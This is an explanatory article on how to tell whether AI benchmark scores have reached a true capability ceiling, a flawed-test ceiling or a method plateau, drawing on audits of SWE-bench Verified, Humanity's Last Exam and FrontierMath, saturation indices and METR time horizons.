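# How to tell whether capability gains in a domain have hit a ceiling

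## What does it mean for a capability to hit a ceiling?

A ceiling on a capability is a level of performance that no system could exceed. The idea comes up in fields where people track scores over many years, such as chess, weather forecasting, the prediction of protein shapes, and lately the testing of artificial intelligence (AI). Scores may stop rising because performance has reached a ceiling, because the test has no harder questions left, or because further progress requires a better method. Observers often conclude that the cause is a ceiling, and sometimes they are right, but the scores alone can look the same in all three cases.

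### Three explanations of a flat curve

A recent example from software is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) made up of 500 faults that programmers repaired in real open-source programs. An AI model receives the written report of a fault and the code from before the repair, and it passes if its own repair satisfies tests it cannot see. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, and scores climbed quickly at first. Then, in the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI asked in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the dataset.

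Hitting a ceiling could mean reaching the task ceiling, which is the best performance any system could achieve on a task given the information it has and the rules it works under. For example, some bug reports may leave out a fact that nobody could guess, so no programmer or machine could reliably produce the right fix.

The trouble may instead be a test ceiling, the highest level of skill that a test can distinguish from slightly lower skill. Hidden tests that reject correct repairs would create one, since a better programmer would fail them too. So would a test that is too easy. Claude Mythos 5, an AI model from Anthropic, scored 99.8% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem exam for high-school students, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). That score can hardly rise, but the same model scored 55.0% on RiemannBench, a set of 25 research-level problems, so it could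 still improve at mathematics in ways its olympiad score would hardly show.

The third explanation is a method plateau, in which one approach stops producing gains but a different approach could produce more. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) illustrates how hard it is to tell this from a task ceiling. It estimates how much error would remain in models that interpret images together with text if developers scaled them up indefinitely. Most of its 40 estimates are near zero, but a few combinations of benchmark and task level off at an error of 20% or more. For those few, more scaling of the same kind would help little, but the estimates don't show whether a different kind of model would do better.

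Headroom is the distance between current performance and the task ceiling. How much is left depends on which of these explanations is correct. A task ceiling leaves none, a method plateau leaves some, and a test ceiling leaves an unknown amount.

SWE-bench Verified scores seemed most likely to hit a test ceiling. OpenAI had software engineers examine 138 problems that one of its older models often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. If no system could pass any of those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the leading models were already within three points of that. In the online discussion *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, one commenter said he had never published an analysis based on the benchmark because it seemed clear that it "saturates well below 100%". He had not been sure that a score of 93.9% was even possible. Claude Mythos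 Preview reached that score in April 2026, and by June Anthropic was reporting 95.5% for Mythos 5.

The flat stretch was therefore not a ceiling of either kind, at least for the recorded score. It is less clear how much of the later rise reflects skill. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could recite the original repair or details of the problem text for certain tasks, so the models had seen some of the answers in training. One of these models solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Scores also rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months on a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of those tasks were broken as well. Some of the broken tasks had tests that accepted incomplete repairs, so the number of broken tasks alone does not show where the test ceiling is.

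### Irreducible error and the biased coin

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and nobody can measure anything about a toss before it happens. The best strategy is to predict heads every time, which is right in 70% of tosses in the long run. Other strategies do worse. For example, predicting heads on a random 70% of tosses and tails on the rest is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. The remaining 30% under the best strategy is irreducible error, the error that even the best possible predictor makes because the available information does not determine the outcome. In classification problems, where the answer is one of a few classes, statisticians call this the Bayes error. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) points out that aiming for further improvement is meaningless once a model has reached the Bayes error.

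A noise ceiling is the highest score obtainable on a test whose reference answers or measurements contain errors. For example, a coin lands heads on 70% of tosses, and a clerk records a random 5% of the outcomes wrongly. Someone who always predicts heads is right on 70% of tosses, but only 95% of those predictions are marked correct, which gives 66.5 points. The other 30% of predictions are wrong, but 5% of them are marked correct by mistake, which adds 1.5 points. The best recorded score is therefore 68%.

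After yearly best scores of 58%, 63%, 67%, 68%, 68% and 68%, no headroom remains. A forecaster who sees only these scores, and knows nothing of the coin or the clerk, may still conclude that a better method will eventually gain the other 32 points, because the scale runs to 100%. A more cautious forecaster might correctly take the flat stretch for a limit, but would put that limit at 68% and blame the coin for all 32 points of failure when the clerk is responsible for two. If somebody later corrects the records, the best score will jump to 70%, which will look like a breakthrough although no predictor has improved. Short tests add to the confusion because, over only 100 tosses, the same predictor will often score five points above or below its long-run value.

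The same scores could have other causes. The "tosses" might come from a computer program that follows an undiscovered rule. Predictors that know only the overall share of heads would stay at 68% until someone worked out the rule, which would raise the recorded score to 95%. That would be a method plateau with a lot of headroom. Or the predictors might already know the rule and never make a mistake, while the clerk writes down 32% of the outcomes wrongly. The recorded score would again be 68%, and the forecaster would believe that flawless systems fail about one time in three. To tell these cases apart, somebody has to examine the coin or check the clerk's work.

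Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, give a general definition of irreducible error. Let x stand for everything a predictor may know about a case, y for the outcome, and ℓ(y′, y) for the penalty for predicting y′ when y occurs. The ideal rule f* picks, for each x, the prediction with the smallest expected penalty. The irreducible error is the average penalty that even this rule incurs:

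irreducible error = E[ℓ(f*(x), y)]

It follows that a raw score means little on its own. An accuracy of 55% is a striking success for someone who predicts the direction of a share price from past returns, and a dismal result for someone who predicts the motion of the Earth from the masses and positions of the sun and the other planets. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore propose a measure they call completeness, the share of the achievable improvement that a model has actually achieved:

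completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − irreducible error)

When the coin's results are recorded correctly, a naive predictor who guesses at random is wrong 50% of the time and the ideal predictor is wrong 30% of the time. A predictor who is wrong 35% of the time has gained 15 of the 20 available percentage points, so its completeness is 75%. The clerk's mistakes raise the ideal predictor's error rate to 32% and this predictor's to 36.5%, but completeness stays at 75%.

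By this measure, cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people value gambles, was 95% complete in economics experiments, despite a seemingly high mean squared error of 67.38. The best model tested of how people imitate random sequences was only 24% complete. A better theory of gambling choices could therefore improve predictions very little without new information about the people or the gambles, whereas a better theory of how people imitate random sequences could improve them a great deal using the information already available. Calculating completeness requires a good estimate of the irreducible error. Fudenberg and colleagues obtained one by collecting many observations of identical cases and finding the best prediction for each, but few fields have the data to do this.

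Estimates for other tests differ on how much room for improvement remains. In GoEmotions, systems label the emotions in short texts, and human annotators often disagree about the labels. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimates that at least about 33% of the error on this test is unavoidable for any system, and concludes that people often overestimate the room for improvement. *AssayBench* (2026) finds substantial room for improvement on a biological task, in which language models predict the genes that will rank highest in a laboratory experiment. Biological noise makes a perfect score impossible, but when researchers repeated an experiment and used the first result to predict the second, the prediction scored nearly twice as high as the best language model, so noise could not account for the models' low scores.

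### Two ways to have little headroom above people

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, question an assumption that writers on superintelligence often make: that there is "ample headroom" above humans, so a sufficiently intelligent machine would far outperform people in virtually every domain. They question it even for a machine with unlimited computing power, constrained only by the laws of physics. They describe two ways the headroom can be small. A task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or so hard that it has a "low ceiling" and even a superintelligence could not do it well. Their main examples of hard tasks are predictions about chaotic systems such as the weather, where tiny uncertainties grow until the forecast is useless.

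Predicting a coin weighted 70–30 is a low-ceiling task, because a child who knows the odds will do as well as any superintelligence, and both will be wrong three times in ten. On a chart that only compares people with machines, this tie looks the same as a tie at tic-tac-toe, where both can play perfectly. Distinguishing the two cases requires looking at how well the people do and why they fail.

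Apart from such cases, there is no reason to expect the ceiling at human level, because a task's ceiling depends on the task rather than on how well people do it. Human performance also varies. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* presents evidence that the range of human ability is substantial compared with the space below it, but leaves open how much space lies above. Machines surpassed people at arithmetic long ago, and Intelligence Explosion's *Plenty of Room Above Us* uses this example to argue that the human level is only "a minor pit stop". Benchmarks can also keep measuring progress past human level, since *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) notes that tests may still separate the best models from one another after those models have matched human scores.

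*Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of AI, makes a more careful version of the argument. It accepts that capabilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus, but argues that there is no reason why these should happen to lie close to the human range. That is a fair reply to anyone who treats human level as the natural end of progress. It does not answer Heninger and Johnson, who also think that many tasks have ample headroom. Their claim is about particular tasks whose ceilings are low enough for people to come near them.

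Ceilings matter to forecasters of superhuman AI because extra intelligence improves performance only where headroom remains. If a plan depends on predicting something with a low ceiling, a far more intelligent planner may have little advantage over a human one. A forecaster who mistakes a method plateau for a ceiling will underestimate future gains.

### Measures, information and resources

A ceiling also depends on how performance is scored. Suppose two people predict a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. One always predicts heads with certainty, and the other always gives heads a 70% chance. If the score is how often the side they consider more likely comes up, both are at the ceiling of 70%. If the score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better, the first averages 0.30 and the second 0.21, so the first can still improve.

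New information can move the ceiling. Filming the coin as it leaves the hand might raise accuracy on the same coin far above 70%. The irreducible error that Fudenberg and colleagues define likewise depends on which facts are known about each case. Past returns are only a small part of what might affect a share price, and a predictor with more of that information would face a different limit. Even with the same kinds of facts, a theory's completeness depends on which cases are chosen, such as which gambles the experimenters offer.

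Resources also matter a great deal for current AI models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with far larger budgets of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) than usual. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, they allowed 5 million tokens per attempt, compared with 64,000 in a typical published evaluation. Scores on that exam, on the research-mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and on a set of command-line tasks kept improving well beyond the usual budgets, while some other benchmarks showed weaker gains. Part of the improvement came from letting models submit more than one answer and, in some runs, telling them whether each was correct, which is help that an ordinary exam does not give. Still, McFadyen and colleagues warn that an apparent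 plateau may reflect a time limit or a cap on the number of steps, and that a model that fails on a tight budget may have run out of tokens.

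## When does a flat score reflect the test rather than the system?

A test can hold scores down if it has a tight token budget, too few hard questions, wrong answers in its key, or a grader that rejects correct work. Leaked questions raise scores without any gain in skill, because the system has already seen the answers.

### How a test runs out

Most benchmarks report the percentage of items that a system gets right, so the scale stops at 100%. Near the top, steady progress looks like it is slowing. A system that halves its error rate from 8% to 4% gains four points, the next halving gains two, and the one after that gains one. On a 100-question test, one point is a single question, so a lucky guess can create or hide a one-point gain.

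A test can also have too few hard problems to show further gains. FrontierMath, a research-mathematics benchmark, has only 43 problems in Tier 4, its most difficult part. All but two are private, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a web page by Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a Tier 4 score of 97.6% for the model of that name, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. A later model can solve at most one more of them, however much better it is at mathematics.

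Often nobody knows whether the last few questions that models get wrong are hard or faulty. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the six models OpenAI listed scored between 92.6% and 96.0%, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes GPQA as clearly saturated. The scores don't show whether gaining the last four points would take more scientific ability or a corrected answer key.

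Faulty graders can be hard to spot because the questions themselves look fine. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that 35.5% of the 138 tasks it audited had hidden tests that accepted only one way of writing the repair. For example, one task's tests import a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One such description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that repaired three faults, and models often fixed only the described fault and failed on the other two. These flaws got through even though three experts had independently reviewed every problem before OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024.

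### Saturation and stagnation

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues studied 60 text-based benchmarks for language models and proposed a measure of saturation. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the test's ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below the ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new kind of model may separate them again. Their slides for the paper give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example of stagnation that can end this way. By September 2026, the five models for which OpenAI listed a score on that version had all scored either 97.5% or 98.5%, so the test had since become saturated.

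Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅, both written as fractions. A score is an average over a limited number of questions, and a different selection of questions would have given a slightly different score. The standard error estimates the typical size of that difference:

SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n_eff )

Here n_eff is the effective number of questions. The standard error of the gap between the two scores combines their separate errors, R expresses the gap as a multiple of that error, and S turns R into an index between 0 and 1:

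SE_Δ = √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_Δ

S = exp(−R²)

If the top five models have identical scores, R is 0 and S is 1. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7, which requires a gap smaller than about 0.6 standard errors, and very high when S is at least 0.9.

n_eff would ordinarily be the number of questions, n, but Akhtar and colleagues use n^0.5 by default. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the full n the largest would have such small standard errors that they would hardly ever count as saturated.

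The result can depend on this choice. Suppose the best model scores 97% on a test of 1,000 items and the fifth-best scores 95%. With the default, n_eff is about 31.6, the standard error of the gap is 4.9 points, R is 0.41 and S is about 0.85, so the test is highly saturated. With the full 1,000 items, the standard error is 0.9 points, R is 2.29 and S is about 0.005, so the test is hardly saturated. The two-point gap would then be statistically significant by the usual 95% standard, which requires an R above 1.96.

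| Best and fifth-best scores | Items | S with n^0.5 | S with full n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% and 95% (worked example) | 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.005 |
| 42% and 40% (invented example) | 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| 97.6% and 73.2% (FrontierMath Tier 4) | 41 | 0.18 | below 0.001 |

The other two rows show a different problem. The index treats the best observed score as the ceiling, so S measures only how close the top five scores are to each other. Five models that score between 40% and 42% therefore get a higher S than five that score between 95% and 97%, although the first group may still have most of the task left to solve. On FrontierMath Tier 4, S is low because the fifth of the models OpenAI listed is far behind, even though the leader has only one problem left to solve. To tell saturation from stagnation, a reader needs the scores themselves and an estimate of the highest score the test allows.

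The formula also treats the two models as if they had answered different questions, but they answer the same ones. If the better model got everything right that the weaker one did, plus 20 more questions, that would be strong evidence of a difference, because luck would rarely favour the same model on all 20.

With the default settings, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. When Akhtar and colleagues replaced n^0.5 with the full n, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories. The index is thus better for comparing the saturation of two benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated, and the figure of 29 would change with another discount.

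In a regression on all the recorded properties, a benchmark's age and the size of its test set predicted saturation most consistently. Older tests were more saturated and larger tests less so. Part of the effect of size comes from the formula itself, in which a larger n (the number of test items) lowers S for any given gap. The effect of age looks modest in the raw figures. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and this trend was not statistically significant on its own.

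Several common precautions against saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks with private test sets were about as saturated as public ones, but only four of the 60 were private, which is too few to show that privacy doesn't help. Tests with open-ended answers were no less saturated than multiple-choice tests. Multilingual tests were less saturated than English-only tests, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Tests written by experts did seem to last longer than others of similar age.

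### Estimating a noise ceiling

The index cannot supply the ceiling, but where the reference answers are measurements, researchers can estimate it by repeating the measurements and checking how well the results agree. Suppose two rounds of an experiment correlate at 0.64, with independent errors of equal size in each. A perfect predictor of the true values would correlate with either round at √0.64 = 0.80. It does better than the repeat experiment because its predictions contain no noise. Using one round to predict the other, as *AssayBench* does, therefore underestimates the noise ceiling. The same reasoning applies to protein structures determined by experiment, which also contain errors.

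A similar calculation works for human labels. Suppose two annotators answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. A system that is always right would match either annotator 90% of the time, so the 82% agreement rate again underestimates the ceiling.

Agreement can also mislead in the opposite way, because two annotators who both misread the instructions in the same manner will agree and be wrong. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes a similar problem in a collection of 400,000 labelled documents. Nobody had specified where one category ended and the next began, so the same errors recur in the training and test portions. A model trained on these labels learns the errors and becomes confident in wrong answers, and its score can keep rising as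 it gets better at reproducing them.

If a grader makes errors, the effect on scores depends on which errors they are. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the relation for human graders. Let θ be a system's true accuracy, s the chance that the grader accepts a correct answer, and a the chance that the grader accepts a wrong one. The recorded score is then

r = sθ + a(1 − θ)

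A perfect system (true accuracy θ = 1) scores s, the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, so s is the noise ceiling. For example, if a grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, the ceiling is 90%. A recorded score of 76% then means a true accuracy of (0.76 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 80%. A ten-point rise in true accuracy raises the recorded score by only seven points, so a faulty grader makes progress look slower at every level. Below a true accuracy of about 67%, this grader also makes systems look better than they are, because the wrong answers it accepts outnumber the correct ones it rejects.

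The formula requires values for s and a, which usually come from having experts recheck a sample of the graded answers. Checking the entire answer key is more thorough but expensive, so auditors often start with the questions that models get wrong. For example, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models on statistics exams and flagged every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. A manual check of the flagged questions found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam, and none in two other exams. The remaining flagged questions were difficult, relied on images, or referred to other questions that the models could not see.

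Automatic checkers cannot yet replace this manual work everywhere. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined image benchmarks, including ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong. AI judges missed almost all the label errors a human annotator found in ImageNet-A, and accepting the judges' corrections raised the best model's score by only 0.4 points.

The number of errors an audit finds also depends on how sure the auditor has to be before counting a label as wrong. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited the test portion of HH-RLHF, a collection of human choices between pairs of chatbot answers. One AI judge confirmed 191 wrong labels, but the count fell to 118 when two of three judges had to agree, and to 38 when all three did. An audit's error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rule used to confirm errors.

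An audit that starts with the questions models fail finds errors that lower scores but misses errors that raise them, such as a question that models get "right" because they make the same mistake as the person who wrote the key. The 59.4% error rate in SWE-bench Verified applies only to tasks that a model often failed, so the rate across all 500 tasks is probably much lower.

### What happened when auditors removed the errors

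Humanity's Last Exam was especially likely to collect wrong answer keys because of how its organisers chose the questions. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (2026) explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that contributors first tried each question on several leading models, and that only questions the models failed went on to human review. A question with a wrong key usually survives this step, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through. If 5% of the attempts had a wrong key and all of those survived, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions, or 27%. Human reviewers would then have had to find them while cutting the set to its final 2,500.

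*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rechecked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution, leading models repeatedly tried to reproduce the answer, and a second group of experts made the final decision. They approved 668 questions unchanged and repaired 1,143. The other 689 remained uncertain, for example because experts disagreed or the question depended on unstated assumptions. Not all of the 73% that were repaired or left uncertain had wrong answers, since some repairs changed only the worked solution, which does not count towards a model's score.

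One of the wrong answers in the key concerned a technique in which a small language model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. The question asked how often the second model would accept a draft if the two models were identical. The answer in the key was "less than always", because of rounding differences in the hardware, but in theory the second model would always accept.

The corrections raised the scores of the seven models in the results table by 7.8 to 11.5 points. GPT-5.2 went from 33.4% to 43.3%, and Gemini 3 Pro, which scored highest both times, went from 40.4% to 48.2%. The ranking stayed the same, except that the corrections broke one tie. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, GPT-5.2 rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because the models had helped pick out suspect answers, which made the audit more likely to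 find errors that had lowered their scores than errors that had raised them.

These figures imply a noise ceiling of roughly 84% on the original test. For most of the models, the gain on the whole test was about 26% of the gain on the changed questions, so the changed questions made up about 26% of the test. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on the old versions of these questions, 20.0%, and scored 50.2% after the corrections. At best, then, roughly two in five correct answers earned credit on the old versions. A flawless system would therefore have scored about 74% from the sound questions and another 10% from the faulty ones. The ceiling is lower if some of the 689 uncertain questions also have wrong answers.

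In September 2026, the highest score that OpenAI listed for Humanity's Last Exam was 65.0%, for a model with access to tools, and three models from Anthropic were within 1.4 points of one another. The top score is probably less than 20 points below the real ceiling, and could be much closer, so the models have probably not stalled with 35 points left to gain. The uncertain questions cannot all be unanswerable, because the ceiling would then be about 56%, which models have already passed. This reasoning fails if the models found the published answers, since a system that knows the key can also score on questions where the key is wrong.

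FrontierMath shows how far off an estimate of a benchmark's error rate can be. Its makers originally estimated that 7% of the problems contained errors. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (October 2025) found that at least one model had solved 165 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3, or 57%. Additional runs were solving fewer and fewer new problems, and Epoch AI guessed that the total would level off below 70% even with unlimited attempts. It allowed 10% for errors, which it considered cautious, and concluded that about 20% of the problems were out of reach for the models of the time.

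By May 2026, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, and Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid. In June it released a second version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. If a third of the problems had no reachable correct answer, nearly all of the shortfall that Epoch AI had estimated in October could have come from the test rather than the models. That is an upper estimate, because some faulty problems may still have accepted a correct solution.

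Backlist's news digest *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose across the board on the corrected version and the rankings stayed broadly similar. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 original problems and removed seven. If correct answers to those 19 problems had all been marked wrong, a flawless mathematician would have scored 62% on the old version, and GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% would have been impossible.

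In both benchmarks, the errors lowered every model's score but barely changed the ranking. A faulty test can therefore still rank models reasonably well, even when it is a poor measure of how much room for improvement is left. This holds while scores are well below the noise ceiling. Once several models are near it, the remaining differences may depend mainly on which models happen to match the wrong answers in the answer key.

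### Leaked questions

Contamination, in which test questions or their answers end up in a model's training data, can make a benchmark look exhausted when the skill it was meant to measure could still improve a lot. It can even raise a score above the noise ceiling. One SWE-bench Verified task has tests that require a parameter called edit_only, which the task description does not explicitly mention. GPT-5.2 solved the task anyway, and its written reasoning included, from memory, the detail that the parameter was added in version 4.1 of Django, the web software the task comes from. A better programmer without that information would probably have failed.

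OpenAI looked for contamination by having one model prompt three others, over as many as 15 turns, to draw out what they had memorized. Given only a task's identification code and a short description of the issue, Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that needed fixing and reproduced a programmer's comment from the code word for word. This method can prove that a model was trained on an answer, but not how much that raised its score, since the model might have solved the task anyway.

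Comparing scores on old and new questions comes closer to measuring the effect of contamination. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it. Because the model might have seen these older vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built another version using vulnerabilities from the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on that version, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%, compared with 78.5% on the older one. The newer vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit, so contamination may not explain the whole drop. But the older version could no longer show any improvement in GPT-6 Astra, while the new one left 61 points to gain.

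## How can progress be measured once a test is exhausted?

A harder test leaves room for scores to rise, but its scores can't be compared directly with those from the old test. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored much lower on the newer version of ExploitBench than the same model had on the older one. To follow progress over several years, researchers need a scale that continues from one test to the next. Some researchers link many tests statistically, some measure tasks by how long they take people, and others compare AI systems' work with that of paid professionals.

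### Linking tests on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each AI model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) describes the method. Each benchmark can distinguish between models for only a short time, but two benchmarks can be compared if the same model scores well away from 0% and 100% on both. Its scores then show how much harder one benchmark is than the other. A chain of such overlaps can connect tests from different years.

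The method gives each model m a capability C_m, and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The expected score is

score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Models far below that point score close to zero, or close to the rate expected from guessing on a multiple-choice test, and models far above it score close to 100%. A steeper slope means scores rise from bottom to top over a narrower range of capability. Capability, difficulty and slope can't be observed directly, so a computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Ho and colleagues did this for about 40 benchmarks and 200 models without running any new tests.

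Here is an invented example with two tests, both with a slope of 1.

| System | Capability | Easy test (difficulty 0) | Hard test (difficulty 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 92.4% | 7.6% |
| B | 6 | 99.8% | 73.1% |
| C | 8 | 100.0% | 95.3% |

If the easy test has 100 questions, B and C will probably both get full marks on it, but they are 22 points apart on the hard test. A is the weakest system, but the link between the tests depends on it because it gets some questions right and some wrong on both. It scores 92.4% on the easy test, which puts it 2.5 units above that test's difficulty, and 7.6% on the hard test, which puts it 2.5 units below that test's difficulty, so the tests are 5 units apart. Without A, we could still tell from the scores that C is better than B, but we could tell little about how either compares with older systems that took only the easy test.

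On the scale Ho and colleagues used, the best models improved by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. In simulated data, their method could detect a doubling of that pace within two to three months.

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI has since rescaled it, and leading models now score around 165, so a model at 166 is not "1% better" than one at 164. The spacing between scores also depends partly on the chosen curve. Replacing every capability C with e^C and adjusting the curve to match would leave every predicted test score unchanged, but it would turn steady progress of one unit a year into gains that grow 2.7-fold each year. Benchmark scores can't be used to determine which version is right, so the index is more reliable for ranking models than for judging whether progress is speeding up.

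The method can also underestimate ability when a test is faulty, because its curve tops out at or near 100%. If a test has a noise ceiling of 84%, as Humanity's Last Exam may have had, a flawless system would score only 84%, and the method would count the missing 16 points as a lack of ability. Results from other benchmarks reduce this error but don't eliminate it.

### Measuring tasks in human time

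METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit that comes from outside the tests. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then run an AI agent on the tasks and fit an S-shaped curve that predicts its chance of success from the length of the task. If t is the human time for a task, the curve has the form

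P(success) = σ(β (log h − log t))

where β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. For example, an agent might complete 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its 50% time horizon is four hours, and its 80% time horizon is one hour. These are hours of human work, and the agent itself may need only minutes.

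The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly about software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months takes a little under five doublings, or one every 4.2 months. But the two horizons were measured on different sets of tasks, so comparing them doesn't give a good estimate of the trend.

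A scale based on how long tasks take people has no maximum, but any collection of tasks has a longest one. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find a quick upper bound on what the model could do, but it reached the test's ceiling and could not find one. METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set a bound by testing alone.

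Longer tasks are expensive because people have to be paid to do them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates the cost of 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Having two people attempt every task would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. A horizon of 27 hours that doubles every 3.6 months would pass 32 hours in less than a month.

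Human performance is also becoming less useful as a reference. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled humans METR had tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. Where models are still behind, success is often hard to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two examples from the update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on hard-to-score tasks, but grading them takes experts' time, and the experts may disagree.

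The time-horizon method assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI, and that multiplying the time by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the second assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The difficulty for AI hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but outside that range it rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steep stretch on a chart of time horizons may partly reflect tasks that were about equally hard.

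The human times are uncertain too. METR defines a task's length as the average time of successful human attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), LessWrong user ErnestScribbler calculates that counting failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. But ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. That would make long tasks look shorter than they should and the newest models' horizons too low compared with those of older models, which would understate the growth rate.

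### Comparing AI with paid professionals

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents can complete real freelance projects to a professional standard. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI introduced it in October 2025, with 240 projects from 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the median project took a professional 11.5 hours and the mean was 28.9 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human reviewers compare its work with what the professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects for which the reviewers decide that a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

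In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.17%, and by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported a rate of 41.3%, which is about 99 projects if Anthropic ran all 240.

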